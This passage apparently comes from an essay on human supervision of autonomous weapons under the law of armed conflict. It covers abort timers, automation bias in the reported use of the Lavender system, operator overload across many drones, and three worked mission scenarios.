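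In a rule meant to protect civilians, "apparent" can't sensibly mean apparent to the person conducting the attack. If it did, the duty would never arise when that person couldn't see anything, and an army could escape it by making sure that nobody looked.

A weapon could use its own sensors to detect some problems and cancel the attack without a person. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's thresholds, for example, a drone would break off its attack if it counted too many civilians. But a weapon can do this only for problems that its designers anticipated and its sensors can measure. A drone that identifies targets by heat and shape will not detect that a ceasefire has begun. The ICRC also insists that the legal duties belong to people, who have to judge whether such automatic checks are good enough for the attack.

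The most convincing answer is that information reaching anyone responsible for the attack should count. Suppose that ten minutes into a drone's hour-long search, an officer at headquarters learns that refugees have entered the area. It is now apparent to the officer that the attack may be unlawful, but the officer can't reach the drone to cancel it. The fault then lies in the earlier decision to use a weapon that nobody could stop, provided that a better one was available.

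Armies lawfully fire shells every day that no gunner can recall, so not every weapon needs an off switch. A shell that flies for 40 seconds leaves very little time for new information to arrive. A Harpy drone can fly for nine hours, about 800 times as long. The time during which nobody can act on new information therefore seems a better test than whether the weapon is autonomous.

Commanders can shorten that time without a continuous link. A drone's timer could run for ten minutes and restart only when an operator sends a renewal. If the officer learned about the refugees at ten past two, the drone would stop by twenty past, whether or not the link still worked. But the enemy could also end the mission by jamming the renewals.

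### How much does a supervisor catch?

A supervisor prevents a wrongful strike only if the link works, the supervisor recognises the problem, and there is still time to act. Suppose the link works 80% of the time, the supervisor recognises half of the problems when it does, and three-quarters of those are early enough to stop. The share of wrongful strikes prevented is

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30%

If wrongful strikes happen at a steady rate, cutting a one-hour mission to 42 minutes would prevent as many as the supervisor would, but not the same ones. The supervisor would stop some of those with visible warning signs, while the shorter time limit would prevent every wrongful strike in the last 18 minutes and none of the earlier ones.

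A person watching the system may recognise fewer than half the problems, because people tend to accept what a computer recommends, which psychologists call automation bias. The Lieber Institute's article cites accounts of Israel's Lavender system, which generated tens of thousands of potential human targets in the war in Gaza. Officers reportedly often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and about 10% of the system's recommendations were reportedly wrong.

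At twenty seconds each, one officer could approve 180 targets an hour, of which about 18 would be wrong. Reviewing 30,000 would take 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. Lavender recommended targets to people and was not an autonomous weapon, so a human formally decided on every attack, but requiring such a decision clearly doesn't guarantee much thought.

The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 also made the final decision themselves. Neither case is a controlled comparison, because nobody knows how many mistakes the same officers would have made without the software, or how many the software would have made without them. The two cases are good evidence that supervision can fail, but they don't show how often it does.

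The type of supervision matters too. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, applies research on human reasoning to different levels of control to identify which could make human control lawful. An operator who has to study a target before approving it has more chance to judge it than one with a few seconds to veto a strike. Human Rights Watch makes the same point about kill switches, which are useful only if there is enough time to press them.

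### One operator, many drones

Time runs short quickly when one person supervises several weapons. Suppose drones request decisions at random and the operator checks one request at a time. If there are n drones, each check takes s seconds, and each drone makes a request every T seconds on average, the share of requests that arrive while the operator is busy is roughly

ns / (ns + T)

In the table, each check takes either 20 seconds, as in the accounts from Gaza, or one minute. Each drone makes a request every ten minutes on average.

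| Drones per operator | Missed with 20-second checks | Missed with one-minute checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9% |
| 5 | 14% | 33% |
| 20 | 40% | 67% |
| 100 | 77% | 91% |

The model is simple and assumes that the operator never returns to a missed request. A tired operator would do worse, and software that put the most doubtful cases first would help. But the trade-off between checking requests carefully and reviewing more of them is hard to avoid. With 20 drones, an operator who checks three times as carefully reviews only a third of the requests instead of 60%.

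When an overloaded operator misses a request, a drone that needs approval holds its fire and may lose the target. A drone that strikes unless the operator objects will attack unsupervised, restrained only by its preset limits.

A broken communications link has the same effect. Under the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which Schmitt quotes, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles that lost communications could not select and engage targets that an operator had not already selected. That is the safer default, but the rule did not cover autonomous weapons.

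Average figures for how often a communications link works can also mislead. If a drone has contact with its operator for 95% of its flight but loses it in the last few kilometres, where the enemy's jammers protect the target, the operator cannot watch or intervene during most of the decisions that matter.

Supervision is most dependable for a gun on a crewed ship, because the operator is on board, the cable to the gun is hard to jam, and there is only one weapon to watch. The ICRC notes that crews of such guns can cancel or suspend an attack when necessary. This does not mean that a person a thousand kilometres away could do the same for a hundred drones.

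### At sea, at the front and over a town

Three missions illustrate how much depends on time and place. The table's rates of change are assumptions. A relevant change is one that would make a supervisor want to reconsider, such as an ambulance arriving or a crew surrendering.

| Mission | Active time | Relevant changes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile seeking warships in empty sea | 5 minutes | One a day | 0.3% |
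| Drone searching a front-line zone | 1 hour | One every 4 hours | 22% |
| Drone loitering over a town | 24 hours | One an hour | Almost 100% |

For the missile, preset limits can do almost everything a supervisor could. Warships are military by nature, few other objects match a strict profile, and a supervisor would have little time to notice a change. A warship might surrender during those five minutes, but that is also a risk with a shell or a torpedo. The mission could satisfy the American position, and also the ICRC's if supervision is not feasible and the missile destroys itself when it finds no target. Human Rights Watch's 2016 position would still rule it out, because nobody decides to attack that particular ship. This seems too strict for a missile that endangers no civilians. But this reasoning holds only if the sea is really empty, so the crew needs recent radar or aircraft reports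 and not just a chart.

Front-line drones are the hardest case. Heller (2023) describes Russian Lancet drones that circle a predetermined area in Ukraine and then engage a preselected target without human intervention. If a person has selected the individual target, the Pentagon would class this as semi-autonomous use, and the operator has at least considered that target. A drone programmed with only a type of target needs much tighter limits.

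For such a drone, the type of target matters most. If it searches for tanks in an evacuated zone, a supervisor has fairly little to correct, apart from strikes on surrendering crews and friendly vehicles. With trucks or people, whether a strike is lawful depends on facts about the individual target, which can't be established by tightening the limits on time or area.

Jamming makes continuous supervision unreliable at the front, but the commander can, for example, divide the hour into four 15-minute periods and let the drone continue only if someone has checked the area and renewed its permission. If a relevant change occurs at a random moment, the drone then stays active for an average of 7.5 minutes afterwards instead of 30. A separate reconnaissance drone can check the area, even if the armed drone has only a brief link. Schmitt argues that attackers must use such outside sources if doing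 so would measurably improve identification and is militarily feasible.

Over the town, preset limits fail at nearly every task in the first table. People go to work, collect children and queue at shops, so a strike that would have harmed nobody at four in the morning could kill dozens at noon. The ICRC's restriction to places without civilians would rule out the mission. Schmitt and Thurnher's warning about the time since a weapon was last programmed also applies fully, and they note that patterns of civilian life change. The Lieber Institute's article suggests that even under the flexible American standard, a loitering munition in a complex urban setting may need more real-time human input than a defensive weapon.

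A supervisor would help a great deal here, but would have to stay alert for 24 hours, or hand over to someone else several times, and keep a link to the weapon throughout. Suppose the commander wants to destroy a rocket launcher hidden somewhere in the town. It would be safer to have an unarmed drone watch the town all day and launch an armed one only after a person has found the launcher and seen who is nearby. The armed drone would then need only a few minutes.
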